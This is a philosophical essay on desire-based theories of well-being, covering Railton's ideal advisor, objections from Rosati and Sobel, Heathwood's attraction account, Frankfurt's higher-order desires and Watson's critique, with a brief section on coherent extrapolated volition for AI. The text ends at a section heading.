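Railton's theory is the best-known account of a person's good that uses an ideal advisor. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) begins with a person's wants, conscious or not, which he calls subjective interests. He thinks these often reflect ignorance or confusion, so he constructs a corrected version.

1. Take an actual person, A, and give him unlimited powers of thought and imagination. Tell him all the facts about his body, mind, history and circumstances, and all the relevant laws of nature. Remove any defect in how he chooses means to his ends. The result is A+.
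2. Ask A+ what he would want A to want, or to seek, if he were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. What A+ wants for himself doesn't matter.
3. Identify the facts about A and his circumstances that lead A+ to this answer. Railton calls them the reduction basis, and says that they give A an objective interest.
4. Whatever would satisfy an objective interest of A is good for A.

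Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. He is homesick, and milk is familiar. He is also dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and make the dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus knows all this, and how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids. He would still want Lonnie to drink them, because they would soon make him feel better and even ease his homesickness.

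A simpler theory could explain why drinking milk would be bad for Lonnie, since Railton says Lonnie would no longer want to act on his craving if he learned what the milk would do to him. The advisor is more useful in explaining why it would be good for Lonnie to read a leaflet about dehydration, since Lonnie-Plus has no use for the leaflet himself. Robertson, in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* (2003), reports that Sobel also thinks a formulation like Railton's avoids this kind of problem.

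Railton thinks the theory can help explain what happens to people. Tad, another traveller in the same state, wants clear fluids, drinks them and recovers, while Lonnie remains listless. Both did what they wanted, but Tad's wants matched his interests better. Even if Lonnie had convinced himself that milk was just what he needed, that belief would not have been enough for him to recover.

Railton holds that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make fluids good for him and also explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them. He is easily misread as saying that fluids are good for Lonnie because Lonnie-Plus wants him to drink them. He compares the advisor to someone who knows all the relevant physics and is therefore one-fifth confident that a sample of uranium will decay at a certain rate. The physical facts, not her confidence, make the probability one fifth, and they also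 explain her confidence.

This gives Railton a partial answer to the Euthyphro objection, because the advisor has a reason for his wish. But the comparison with physics isn't perfect. Physicists can say what makes a fact relevant to radioactive decay without mentioning anybody's confidence. It is harder to say what makes a fact about Lonnie relevant to his good without mentioning what he or Lonnie-Plus would want. If someone could, the advisor's preferences would only be evidence of what is good for Lonnie. Otherwise, they still determine which facts count.

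Railton also admits that the procedure may interfere with what it is supposed to measure. A+ may be unable to set aside his own desires when he considers what he would want in A's place. Surveys of ordinary preferences have a milder form of this problem, because asking people what they prefer can change the answer. Railton concludes that anyone who attributes interests to people should allow for such effects, but he does not think they are a reason to doubt that the interests exist.

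The ideal advisor resembles the ideal observer that Roderick Firth described in 1952. Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, is consistent, and has no personal stake in the matter or special attachment to anyone involved. The observer's reactions determine what is morally right, and the same standard applies to everyone. An ideal advisor, by contrast, advises one person and starts from that person's desires. The squash player's advisor cares about her opponent only as much as an informed version of her would, while the observer would give both players equal consideration.

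Because Railton's advisors are personal, he accepts that some people may have objective interests in things that others find repulsive. He holds that cruelty is morally bad, but he thinks it would be wishful to assume that it could never be part of anyone's good. So his theory is not meant to solve the problem of malicious preferences.

### Why should anyone listen to her advisor?

People usually take advice because the advisor knows more, as a doctor does, or because the advisor shares their concerns, as an old friend does. An ideal advisor seems to offer both advantages, but having all that information may stop her from sharing the person's concerns. Suppose a novelist's advisor has vividly taken in how quickly readers forget almost every book, and no longer cares about novels. She may still want the novelist to go on writing, since she knows that giving up would make the novelist miserable.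 But the novelist writes because she thinks novels matter, not to avoid misery, and her advisor no longer thinks they matter.

This is the objection from authority that Connie Rosati pressed in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Norlin (1995), in a review of the paper, reports that it starts from the claim that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, which Railton accepts too. (Rosati also doubts that one mind could take in all the perspectives that full information requires, which is a separate argument.)

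Railton does explain why people would care about their advisors' wishes. Someone who wonders whether a thing she wants is really good for her usually suspects that she knows too little or isn't thinking clearly. Her doubt would presumably weaken if she learned that, once informed and rational, she would still want herself to want it, and grow if she learned the opposite. Railton grants that this response may be "merely psychological" rather than a requirement of reason. The response is also most plausible when the advisor is recognizably the same sort of person as she is. The novelist could reasonably ask whether her advisor had learned something about novels or had just lost interest in them.

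The novelist might listen to the advisor anyway, because the advisor knows more. But a doctor has authority because she knows about the patient's health, which doesn't depend on what the doctor wants. If the ideal advisor has authority for the same reason, she must know something about the novelist's good that doesn't depend on what she, the advisor, wants. The advisor's wishes would then be evidence of the novelist's good. David Enoch has developed a related point into a general challenge to idealization.

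Rosati's own proposal, which she calls two-tier internalism, sets conditions on when an idealized reaction counts. As Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, explains it, something can be good for a person only if both of these are true:

- Under conditions that are ideal for judging her own good, she would want it for her actual self, considering her actual situation as someone about to enter it.
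- Under ordinary good conditions, she cares about what she would want under those ideal conditions.

A person in ordinary good conditions is not asleep, drunk, deluded, clinically depressed or in the grip of intense emotion. So the squash player's indifference to advice while she is furious does not count against the advice. The novelist's indifference does count against it if she is calm and sober, has considered the kind of person full information would make her, and sees no reason to care what that person wants. She need not already want what is good for her, but she must care about the judgment that identifies it as good for her.

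Hawkins doubts that any single set of ideal conditions could satisfy both requirements, because people disagree about which conditions have authority. She describes Maud, a religious ascetic who believes that pleasure comes from the devil. Maud may well care what she would want under some improved conditions, but those conditions need not be the ones that reveal her good. This argument assumes that there are facts about Maud's good for the ideal conditions to reveal. A preferentist would deny this and say that whatever Maud would want under the right conditions is thereby good for her.

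But the preferentist still has to say which conditions are right. Suppose Maud gives authority only to what she would want after years of fasting and prayer. If the preferentist uses those conditions, the theory will probably endorse the life Maud already leads, and it can't correct whatever mistakes led her to choose those conditions. If the preferentist insists on scientific information and careful reasoning instead, Maud has no more reason to listen than the novelist did. Many people would accept a requirement of true beliefs and valid logic, which seems modest, but the theory is supposed to explain what is good for Maud too.

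Rosati also objects that a full-information account identifies a person with her current motivations and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. This objection is easier to answer. A timid man may have an ideal of courage that conflicts with most of what he wants from day to day. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such an ideal is also one of the man's motivations, so the account can include it. That seems right, though it leaves open how much weight the advisor should give an ideal that the man rarely acts on.

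A person may accept advice and follow it, yet not respond positively to the result. Hawkins describes Samia, a newspaper writer who gets no pleasure from writing, is depressed by it and sees no value in it. Hawkins cannot believe that writing is good in itself for Samia at that time, whatever anyone says in its favour. She therefore proposes that something a person is aware of is good in itself for her only if she responds positively to it or has an ongoing attachment to it. This condition applies to goods that a person already has, not to choices, so a beginner who hates her first years of writing may be right to persevere if she will come to love it. A preferentist could accept the condition, but would then have to admit that an ideal advisor's approval isn't enough to make something good for a person.

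### When the advisor recommends a sacrifice

An advisor can know everything, share all of a person's concerns and still want something that is bad for her. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) quotes the philosopher Robert Adams's observation that one "may clearheadedly do what is worse for oneself out of regard for virtue". People may also give up their own good for someone else's. In such cases more information need not change what they want.

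In Heathwood's example, you and a friend both secretly want the last slice of a pizza. You say you're full and let your friend have it. You crave the slice all evening but never regret your choice. You seem to have made a small sacrifice. But a theory on which your good is what you most want implies that you did what was best for yourself, since you most wanted to give the slice away. Appealing to an ideal advisor does not solve this problem. If she shares your view of what friends owe each other, she will want you to give the slice away, even though she knows exactly how good it would have tasted.

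The obvious remedy is to count only what people want for themselves, as Sidgwick did. Heathwood objects that excluding every desire about other people or things removes too much. If someone's greatest wish is that her team win, its victory is surely good for her, although the wish isn't about her. Counting only what the advisor wants for a person's own sake would be more accurate. But the natural explanation of "for her own sake" is that the advisor wants it because it is good for her, and the theory was supposed to explain what makes something good for her.

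Stephen Darwall turned this difficulty into a different theory of well-being in *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002). He argues that what is good for someone is what one ought to want for her insofar as one cares about her. To avoid circularity, he treats caring about a person as an attitude we can recognize without already having an idea of her good. Even if he is right about that, the word "ought" makes his theory about which wishes are justified rather than which wishes anyone has. A preferentist could replace "ought to want" with "would want" and ask what a fully informed advisor who cared about the person would want for her. But information doesn't guarantee such care, since some people despise themselves and might still do so after learning more. Requiring the advisor to care is therefore a form of thick idealization, though a mild one, since it requires goodwill towards one person without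 listing what is good for her.

Heathwood's answer keeps well-being tied to desire without using an advisor. He distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, wanting something is just being disposed to try to get it, so people want whatever they voluntarily choose. In the other sense, people want what genuinely attracts them, so they can voluntarily do things they have no desire to do. Heathwood borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who longs to go for a country walk but goes with a sinking heart to comfort a depressed acquaintance. In the behavioural sense he most wants to make the visit, although only the walk appeals to him. Heathwood thinks that the only thing that benefits people in itself is satisfying desires of genuine attraction.

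Heathwood can therefore explain the pizza case. You chose to give the slice away, but eating it was what attracted you, so you lost out. If you would have been delighted to see your friend eat it and ashamed to take it yourself, giving it away may have been best for you. Heathwood accepts this result, and it seems right, because generous people don't always make a sacrifice when they give something up. He also avoids Darwall's difficulty, because he can describe what attracts someone without first saying what is good for her.

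It would be hard to add this answer to an advisor theory, because Heathwood rejects idealization and counts what attracts the actual person, whereas an advisor theory counts what the advisor wants for that person. Suppose the advisor is a warmer and more generous version of you, and is genuinely attracted to your giving away the pizza, your savings and a kidney. Her enthusiasm doesn't make these sacrifices good for you if you would make them reluctantly. Counting only what attracts you would solve that problem, but then clear fluids, which don't attract Lonnie, would be good for him only as a means to other things he wants, such as feeling better.

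## Whether one mind can compare all the lives a person might lead

An ideal advisor can recommend one life over another only if she knows what both would be like. Rosati and Sobel both doubted that any mind could know this about all the lives open to a person. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel concludes that the full-information approach is unworkable. His four objections to ideal advisors are that a person's informed selves at different times may disagree, that remembering a life differs from living it, that gathering the memories might drive the advisor mad, and that she might end up thinking the actual person would be better off dead.

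### What a description leaves out

People can often compare options from descriptions alone. Someone choosing between two flats can read about the rents and the journey to work, and people know that a day at the beach is better than a day of being stung by wasps without trying both. But some knowledge seems to require experience. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. Philosophers still argue about whether she learns a new fact, but she gains something that could affect what she wants.

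Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, makes a similar point about choosing between two films. Besides information about the films, the chooser needs to know how each would affect her, which she can learn only by seeing them. A full-information theory that takes this seriously must require the advisor to have experienced all the lives available to the person.

Whole lives are harder to sample than films because they change the person who leads them. Forty years in a convent would shape a woman's tastes and attachments, and what prayer is like for her at the end. Sobel's argument relies on the claims that a person has to experience some lives to evaluate them, and that experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. If both are true, the advisor can't get the information she needs simply by living every life.

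### The serial model and the amnesia model

On the serial model, the advisor lives the lives one after another and remembers the earlier ones as she goes. Campbell (2006) illustrates the problem with this model in *Phenomenal Well-Being*. If all of a person's possible lives include 1963, the assassination of John F. Kennedy will shock the advisor in the first life she tries, but in later ones she will know it is coming. She never finds out what those later lives are like for someone who doesn't know about the assassination in advance. She also can't find out what it is like never to have left one's village if she remembers twenty years of travelling.

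The order of the lives would also affect how a person ranks them. Campbell observes that a person may rank the same ice cream lower after tasting Mint Chocolate Chip than after tasting Lima Bean Delight.

On the amnesia model, the advisor forgets everything before each life begins, lives it as if it were her only one, and recalls all the lives at the end. Campbell compares this to having dreams that seem real while they last and remembering them vividly on waking. The model solves the problem about Kennedy because the news is new to her in each life.

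Sobel objects to the final step. A villager may have been content partly because she had no idea what else there was. When the advisor recovers the memory of that life together with the memories of all the others, she may find it hard not to see the villager's life as cramped. She judges it from an outlook that the villager never had, and nothing guarantees that she can judge it fairly.

He also suspects that the process would drive the advisor insane. We could add sanity to the conditions C, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the actual person to speak for her would go mad, leaving no suitable advisor. This objection seems weaker than the one about memory, because it depends on how much strain a mind can take, and a theorist can always imagine a tougher mind.

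Don Loeb pointed out in 1995 that learning enough about every option would take lifetimes, and that repeating experiences can leave people bored, bitter or indifferent. Campbell replies that amnesia makes every repetition like the first time, which deals with the boredom. But Loeb also doubts that a mind free of ordinary psychological limits would still be the person whose good is in question. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind desire-based theories as the thought that the ends by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to her own. The more we strengthen the advisor to survive the process, the harder it is to be sure her ends meet this condition.

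Loeb considers limiting the information to the science of the person's own day, as Brandt did, and finds the result implausible. This limit would mean that a patient who died of an infection before anyone knew about germs had nothing to gain from a surgeon who washed his hands.

Velleman adds that there is no single way to make a person omniscient. Nobody can know everything, so we would have to alter her mind considerably, and different alterations might leave her wanting different things. This could happen in Shemmer's example of a religious conversion, where full information permits a person to convert but doesn't require it. One fully informed version of her converts and wants her actual self to do the same, while another, who knows just as much, does not.

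### Sympathy, obtuseness and ice cream

Rosati's argument is about character rather than memory. Norlin explains it with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. The advisor must be sensitive to other people's feelings to appreciate the sympathetic life from the inside, but insensitive to them to appreciate the obtuse life as the obtuse person does. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is different, because eating either one doesn't change her tastes. An advisor who could take on both characters would have to lack any personality of her own on which to base a preference for either life.

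Shemmer reads Rosati and Sobel as arguing that the advisor would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time, which is impossible. He thinks the argument succeeds against the usual statement of the theory, though not against every reading of Railton's version. Norlin is less convinced and says Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to vexing problems.

Campbell argues that the advisor can compare two points of view without occupying both at once. He grants that nobody could fully appreciate, at the same moment, a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and a sadist's delight in causing it. But the same is true of the tastes of chocolate and strawberry, which people compare without difficulty.

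I think this is right about timing but doesn't answer Rosati. Someone comparing two ice creams from memory judges both by how much she enjoyed them. But the sadist and the philanthropist disagree about what makes a life worth having, so an advisor who remembers being both still needs a standard for ranking their lives. She could use the sadist's, the philanthropist's, or one of her own, though we would then want to know where her own came from.

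Campbell has a standard because he asks only how good a life feels from the inside, which is narrower than well-being. His advisor reports which life was more satisfying, not which one she wants for the person, and he suggests that even a lab rat might do this by pressing levers. He therefore expects all competent judges to agree. He also accepts that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and he hopes that most people's ideal selves would not want it for them. So his advisor can compare lives only because he no longer asks what she prefers, which suits a hedonist but doesn't help a preferentist. Campbell says that if there were no fact about how satisfying each life is, he would know of no adequate answer to the problem of judges who disagree.

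### Three informed selves who disagree

Sobel calls that problem "too many voices". People's outlooks change as they age, and information would remove only the disagreements caused by ignorance. Suppose a woman could become a foreign correspondent (life A), raise a family in her home town (B) or enter a convent (C). Fully informed versions of her at three ages rank these lives as follows.

| Informed self | Ranking |
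|---|---|
| At 25 | $A \succ B \succ C$ |
| At 45 | $B \succ C \succ A$ |
| At 75 | $C \succ A \succ B$ |

Each ranking is consistent. But A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, all by two to one, so every life loses to another. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this pattern among voters in the eighteenth century.

Campbell points out a problem with letting a person's oldest self decide, though she may seem the best qualified because she has the most experience. A woman of fifty has many possible futures, and therefore many possible old women to consult, who may disagree with each other.

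Giving the three selves different weights is less help than it sounds. Let the weights be $w_{25}$, $w_{45}$ and $w_{75}$, adding up to 1. The selves who prefer A to B then have a combined weight of

$$w_{25} + w_{75} = 1 - w_{45}$$

which is more than a half whenever $w_{45}$ is less than a half. The same goes for the other two comparisons. So the cycle survives any set of weights in which every self has less than half the total. If one self has more than half, her ranking simply wins, and we are back to letting one age decide.

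Another possibility is Campbell's points system, which gives a life two points for each other life it beats, one for each it roughly equals and none for each that beats it. He designed it for cases in which differences are too small to notice. If X roughly equals Y, and Y roughly equals Z, but X is clearly better than Z, then X gets three points, Y two and Z one. This works well for him because he assumes that all lives already have a place on one scale of satisfaction, so the points only have to recover it.

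If we score the majority votes among the woman's three selves with these points, each life has one win and one defeat, so each gets two points. Now add a fourth life, D, in the same convent as C but in a damper cell. All three selves rank D immediately below C. B and C beat D and rise to four points each, while A, the correspondent's life, loses to D and stays on two. A has fallen behind B and C because we added a life that none of the selves would choose over C.

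We might instead ask how strongly each self prefers one life to another and add up the answers. We would then need a common unit for measuring a woman's enthusiastic preferences at twenty-five and her calmer ones at seventy-five. Choosing that unit is much like deciding how to compare the welfare of two different people. We can't get it from her rankings, just as we can't get the weights or the points from them. She may have a view about which age should count most, but that view could be different at each age.

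The problem gets worse if her preferences depend on which life she leads. Suppose she would prefer B if she led A, and A if she led B. If her preferences determine which life is better for her in both cases, A is both worse and better for her than B. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* responds that what counts is how a person feels about a life while leading it, not how she would have felt about it if she had never led it. This removes the contradiction, but it gives up the idea preferentism started from, that a person's preference between two lives determines which is better for her. A man who has lost the desire for anything better would also do well by this test, since he likes his life while he is leading it.

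### Better off dead

Sobel's remaining objection is that the advisor may have become used to much better things. Most people would be appalled at the prospect of severe brain damage, and some would say they would rather die. An advisor with vast knowledge and perfect reasoning might feel the same about an ordinary person's life and wish that person dead for her own good. The advisor would be judging that life by how far it falls short of what she is used to, which is a poor guide to whether it is worth living for someone who has never known anything else.

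The advisor may be mistaking a low level of well-being for a loss. Psychologists typically find that losses weigh about twice as heavily as gains of the same size. If we corrected the advisor's preferences so that she valued a life the same whatever she compared it with, she would stop seeing an ordinary life as a terrible fall from her own. This correction is minimal, because it requires only consistency. But it doesn't settle how good a life has to be to be worth living, and she might still set that standard too high.

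She could try instead to adjust her wishes to suit the actual person. Shemmer argues that this would require a standard, which the advice model doesn't provide. One obvious rule is that she should want for the actual person whatever she wants for herself, except things the person wouldn't enjoy. But Shemmer objects that this rule relies on the ideas of pleasure and well-being that the theory was supposed to explain.

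### Asking the advisor to know less

Mark Murphy notes that Sobel and Rosati are attacking theories that require full information, and that a theory that requires less might escape their objections. Norlin similarly suggests that Rosati might accept a theory in which "full information" meant everything a person is capable of knowing.

This reply preserves a constitutive theory and its best cases, since nobody has to live every possible life to learn that a glass contains petrol or that a pie will cause an allergic reaction. The theory does worse with choices that change people. Suppose the woman can learn about the convent only from books and a week's visit, and then prefers it. The theory implies that the convent is better for her, even if she would have come to hate it within a year. We could add the information that she would hate it. But she might also have come to love it after ten years,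 and the more information of this kind we add, the closer we get to requiring her to compare all the lives she might lead, which was the original problem.

### Leaving some lives unranked

Sobel's argument is most damaging if a theory of well-being has to rank every pair of lives, and it isn't obvious that it does. A theory of baldness that classified every head as definitely bald or not bald would be suspect, and the same may be true of a theory that always determined whether a correspondent's life would be better for someone than a nun's. A preferentist could say that one life is better for a person than another only if all her informed selves prefer it, and that otherwise neither is better.

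This rule can never produce a cycle, because each self's ranking is consistent and the rule keeps only the comparisons on which all the selves agree. It needs no weights and is compatible with a constitutive theory. But in the example it implies only that the dry cell is better for the woman than the damp one, so it would not help someone choose between a career, a family and a convent.

The rule also gives every informed self a veto, so we have to decide which selves count as informed. If we include a version of the woman whom a cult has taught to prefer the damp cell, even that ranking disappears. We can't exclude her for lacking information, because she may have all the facts about cults, cells and her own history. We would have to say what was wrong with how she came to her preference.

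### Judging a life from outside

Anton Tupa, who defended a desire theory in a 2006 doctoral thesis, denies that an advisor must take up a life's point of view to assess it. He thinks she can know all the relevant facts about the life, and he doubts that knowing what an experience is like is itself evaluative in any important way. Beaulieu argues that with a good enough memory, an advisor could appreciate conflicting viewpoints. If either is right, one advisor with a stable character could compare all the lives.

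Judging a life from outside has an advantage. A heroin addict may think heroin is wonderful, and an advisor who took on his outlook to understand his life might come to agree. An advisor who only knew that he felt this way could take it into account without sharing his enthusiasm.

But convent life may have a value that an outsider can't see. An advisor who judges it by the woman's present values will know that the nuns find prayer absorbing and that the addict finds heroin absorbing, and may treat both as facts about how those lives change people. Many of us want to say that the nun has learned to appreciate something, while the addict has merely become dependent. The theory remains coherent if it uses only the woman's present values, but then it supports this distinction only if those values already include it. If it counts the nun's outlook and not the addict's, whatever the woman now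 thinks, it relies on a view about which changes are improvements.

### A parliament of possible selves

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson asked whether Sobel's objections also threaten coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Roughly, he proposed that a very powerful AI should be guided by what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further. The AI might first have to work out what individuals would want under those conditions, which looks a lot like consulting their ideal advisors.

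Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest an idea borrowed from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would then vote and trade with each other in a parliament. No member has to live more than one life, so none needs amnesia or has to recall a thousand lives at once. The voting and trading are supposed to deal with the many voices. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that the objection about being better off dead may still hold.

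They see other difficulties too. No member has lived all the lives, so members may misjudge the ones they haven't lived. If most of the paths would drive the person mad, choosing members at random could produce a parliament made up mostly of mad members. And sufficiently detailed simulations might themselves be beings we owe moral consideration.

The parliament doesn't remove the cycle. If the woman's three selves are the only members and have one vote each, two of them will want to replace whatever life the parliament chooses. Trading may help if some of them care much more than others about the outcome. Otherwise the result depends on the rules, such as the rule for which life they get if they can't agree.

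How much this matters depends on what the parliament is for. Muehlhauser and Williamson offer it as a way for an AI to find out, with reasonable accuracy, what is good for someone, and they say that they would feel better informed about their own values if they knew how such a parliament had voted. They don't claim that its decisions make a life good for her. As a source of evidence, the parliament can be useful even if its rules are somewhat arbitrary, as a panel of doctors can. Arbitrary rules are a bigger problem for a constitutive theory, because they would then help to determine whether the woman would be better off in the convent. But a preferentist who treats the vote only as evidence has to say what it is evidence of, and Sobel's argument casts doubt on the answer "what she would prefer if fully informed".

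## Higher-order desires and reflective endorsement

Another version of the reply to preferentism's critics counts only the desires that a person endorses after thinking them over. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes, for example, finds fault with his craving without the help of an ideal advisor. Endorsing or rejecting a desire in this way doesn't require knowing what every possible life would be like, so most of the difficulties about comparing lives do not arise.

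### Frankfurt's three addicts

The best-known account of endorsement comes from Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. He wanted to explain what makes someone a person and what makes a will free, not what makes a life go well. Other animals have desires too, but he thought that only human beings seem to want to have different ones. He uses three terms:

- A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it, such as a desire to take a drug.
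- A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire.
- A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves the person to act.

A person can want to have a desire without wanting it to move him to act. A physician who treats addicts, for example, might want to crave the drug himself because he thinks he could help them more if he knew what their craving was like. He may have no wish to take the drug, and may even arrange things so that he can't.

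Frankfurt then imagines three men with the same physical addiction. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it, but always gives in. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he has a second-order volition that the desire to abstain be the one that moves him. Because he identifies with that desire, he can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which of them moves him. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it began to fade.

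A preferentist can turn this into a rule about a person's good:

> Getting x is good for A if, and because, A wants x and, on reflection, wants to be moved by that desire.

This deals with disowned desires, the third of the six objections. Satisfying the smoker's craving does not count, because he doesn't want the craving to move him. Parfit's offer of a lifetime of injections also loses its appeal, since the thousands of desires it would satisfy are ones you never wanted to have. The rule filters desires rather than idealizing them, but much of its attraction is that the person herself decides what it removes.

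Under this rule, the willing addict's craving counts because he approves of it. If Parfit's drug also made people delighted to be addicted, their desire for the injections would count too, and accepting the offer might look like a good idea again. You could insist on using the attitudes you had before the first injection, but you would then have to explain why your earlier self has more authority than your later one.

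Frankfurt assumes that the addicts can't resist their cravings. In *Craving for drugs*, Hanna Pickard argues that this is mistaken. Her argument matters for whether the unwilling addict is as helpless as he thinks. It matters less for the rule about his good, because a smoker can disown a craving that he could have resisted.

### Wanting to want

Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014) report in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own* that Frankfurt later denied that identifying with a desire explains what it is to value something. David Lewis thought that valuing something was a second-order desire, a desire to desire it. He defended this view in the 1989 symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value*, whose other contributors were Michael Smith and Mark Johnston. According to Lewis, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which are those in which we have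 the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it.

Suppose a man is bored by opera but wishes he loved it. Frankfurt's account is of little help here, because the man has no desire to hear opera and so has none to endorse. On Lewis's account he may already value opera, provided he would still want to love it if he imagined it fully. He may, for example, be picturing the company in the interval more clearly than the four hours of singing. Sobel reports that Lewis defended this test by pointing out that when people aren't sure whether something would be good for them, they ordinarily try to imagine it better.

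Lewis's account would work better if it counted only cases in which people want to desire something for its own sake. The physician wants to crave the drug only as a means to understanding his patients, so he doesn't value the drug. Lewis also meant to explain value in general, so a preferentist who borrows his account must replace "we" with the person whose good is in question. Lewis admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been valuable if people had had different dispositions. This is less of a worry for preferentists, who already believe something like it about a person's good.

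With two orders of desire, we can also describe differences that a single desire can't capture. Someone may be fairly sure that friendship matters enormously, and completely sure that neat handwriting matters a little. Smith considers whether the strength of her second-order desire could represent how sure she is, while the strength of the desire she wants to have represents how important the thing is. He thinks his own theory, on which evaluative judgments are beliefs, explains the difference better. Even if the two orders do represent it, they show only that her desires are more complicated, not why some of them should overrule others.

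### Only another desire

In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) asks why anyone should care about her higher-order volitions. Someone could be as indifferent to which of her second-order desires wins as the wanton addict is about his first-order desires. Adding a second-order desire to a conflict adds another competing desire, but doesn't give it any special status. If a second-order desire needs support from a third-order desire, that one will need support from a fourth, and so on without end.

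Frankfurt anticipated the regress and answered that when someone commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question arises. A man who wholly wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work needn't ask whether he also wants to want that. Watson objects that refusing to go any higher is arbitrary. If the commitment is what matters, the hierarchy of desires adds very little, and people usually commit themselves to courses of action rather than to desires. A woman deciding whether to train as a nurse thinks about nursing, not about which desires she would like to have. Frankfurt concedes in a footnote that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, and that these express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences.

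Smith made a related complaint against Humean theories, on which reasons for action depend on desires. As Sobel reports it, the complaint is that these theories have no grounds for appealing to a second-order desire rather than to whichever desire is stronger. Suppose the smoker's craving is stronger than his wish to be rid of it. His wish is about the craving, but a desire doesn't gain authority over something just by being about it. He might also wish he had been born taller, and that wish has no authority over his height. We would need some other reason to give his wish to be rid of the craving more weight than the craving itself.

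The smoker's wish may have more support than this comparison allows. He probably wants to lose his craving because he wants to be healthy, save money and climb the stairs without stopping. If he stopped caring about those things, he might stop minding the craving too. But if that is why he disapproves of the craving, his other desires count against smoking, and his disapproval reflects those desires. Endorsement is then useful as evidence of what is good for him, but this doesn't explain why it should determine what is good for him.

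Endorsement may not even identify which desires are a person's own. An alcoholic can sincerely want to stop drinking, but Sayre-McCord and Smith point out that her desire to drink is still a central part of who she is. They propose that a desire is characteristic of someone if it is stable, meaning it tends to survive experience, new information and reflection. By this test, both the desire to drink and the wish to stop may be hers. They add that being hers in this sense does not by itself give a desire normative significance, since addiction or a childhood trauma can make a desire very stable.

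Watson's own solution distinguishes desires by their source instead of their order. To value something, a person must judge it worthwhile, and her values are the aims and principles she would put forward, in a calm and honest moment, as part of a good and defensible life. A man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil places no value on satisfying them. The discomfort they cause only gives him a reason to get rid of them, and a cold shower might do that as well as satisfying them. Watson argues that nobody can disown all her values at once, because she can reject some of them only on the basis of others. This stops the regress without a still higher desire.

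It also makes the theory harder for a preferentist to use. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, doubts that things could be valuable because people believe that they are. If chocolate ice cream is better for him than vanilla, that is more plausibly because he likes it more than because he believes it is better for him. The same difficulty arises for Watson's judgments of worth. Someone who judges that prayer is worthwhile seems to be judging something about prayer that could be true or false whatever she thinks, so her judgment can't make it true. But if her endorsement is only another desire, we still need to explain why it outranks the others.

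### Huckleberry Finn and the obedient wife

Endorsement gives the right verdict about the unwilling addict because he endorses the better of his two desires. Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, does not endorse his better desire, which is to help Jim escape from slavery. As they travel down the Mississippi, Huck believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He sets out to report Jim, but when he meets two men looking for runaways, he lies to protect his friend. Afterwards he despises himself for being too weak to do right. Jonathan Bennett discussed the case in 1974 as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality.

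Huck's attitudes have much the same structure as the unwilling addict's. He disapproves of one of his desires and thinks he ought to be moved by another, but he acts on the one he disapproves of. If endorsement decides which desires count, then keeping Jim safe does no more for Huck than the drug does for the addict, and turning Jim in would have been better for Huck. It is hard to believe that Huck would have been better off betraying his closest friend. This is a claim about Huck's own good, so a preferentist can't avoid the problem by saying that the case is about morality.

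Lewis's demand for imaginative acquaintance helps a little. Later in the novel, Huck writes to Jim's owner to tell her where Jim is. He then remembers how kind Jim has been to him and tears up the letter, saying "All right, then, I'll go to hell". Remembering Jim vividly changes what Huck does, but he still thinks he is doing wrong. More vivid memories might eventually change what he approves of as well, though weeks on a raft with Jim have not yet done so.

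Sayre-McCord and Smith think Huck acts freely, because he is responding to evidence of the humanity he shares with Jim. This seems a much better account of what is admirable about him. It also depends on what Huck has reason to do, regardless of what he endorses, so it relies on a normative standard that doesn't come from his preferences.

A similar problem arises with a woman brought up to approve of her own subordination. Suppose she believes a good wife obeys her husband. Sometimes she wants to keep some of her wages, and each time she reproaches herself for being selfish. Counting only endorsed desires would exclude her wish to keep the money but include her wish to obey.

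Watson recognizes that upbringing can leave people with attitudes they don't endorse. Someone may feel a strong aversion to divorce while seeing no justification for staying married, and he says that such an aversion isn't a value. But the obedient wife does see a justification for obeying. In a calm moment, she would say that obedience is part of a good life for a woman, so she passes Watson's test. People learn what to approve of as well as what to want, sometimes from those who will benefit. More information might change her mind, although some preferences of this kind survive it.

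### Who may overrule a desire?

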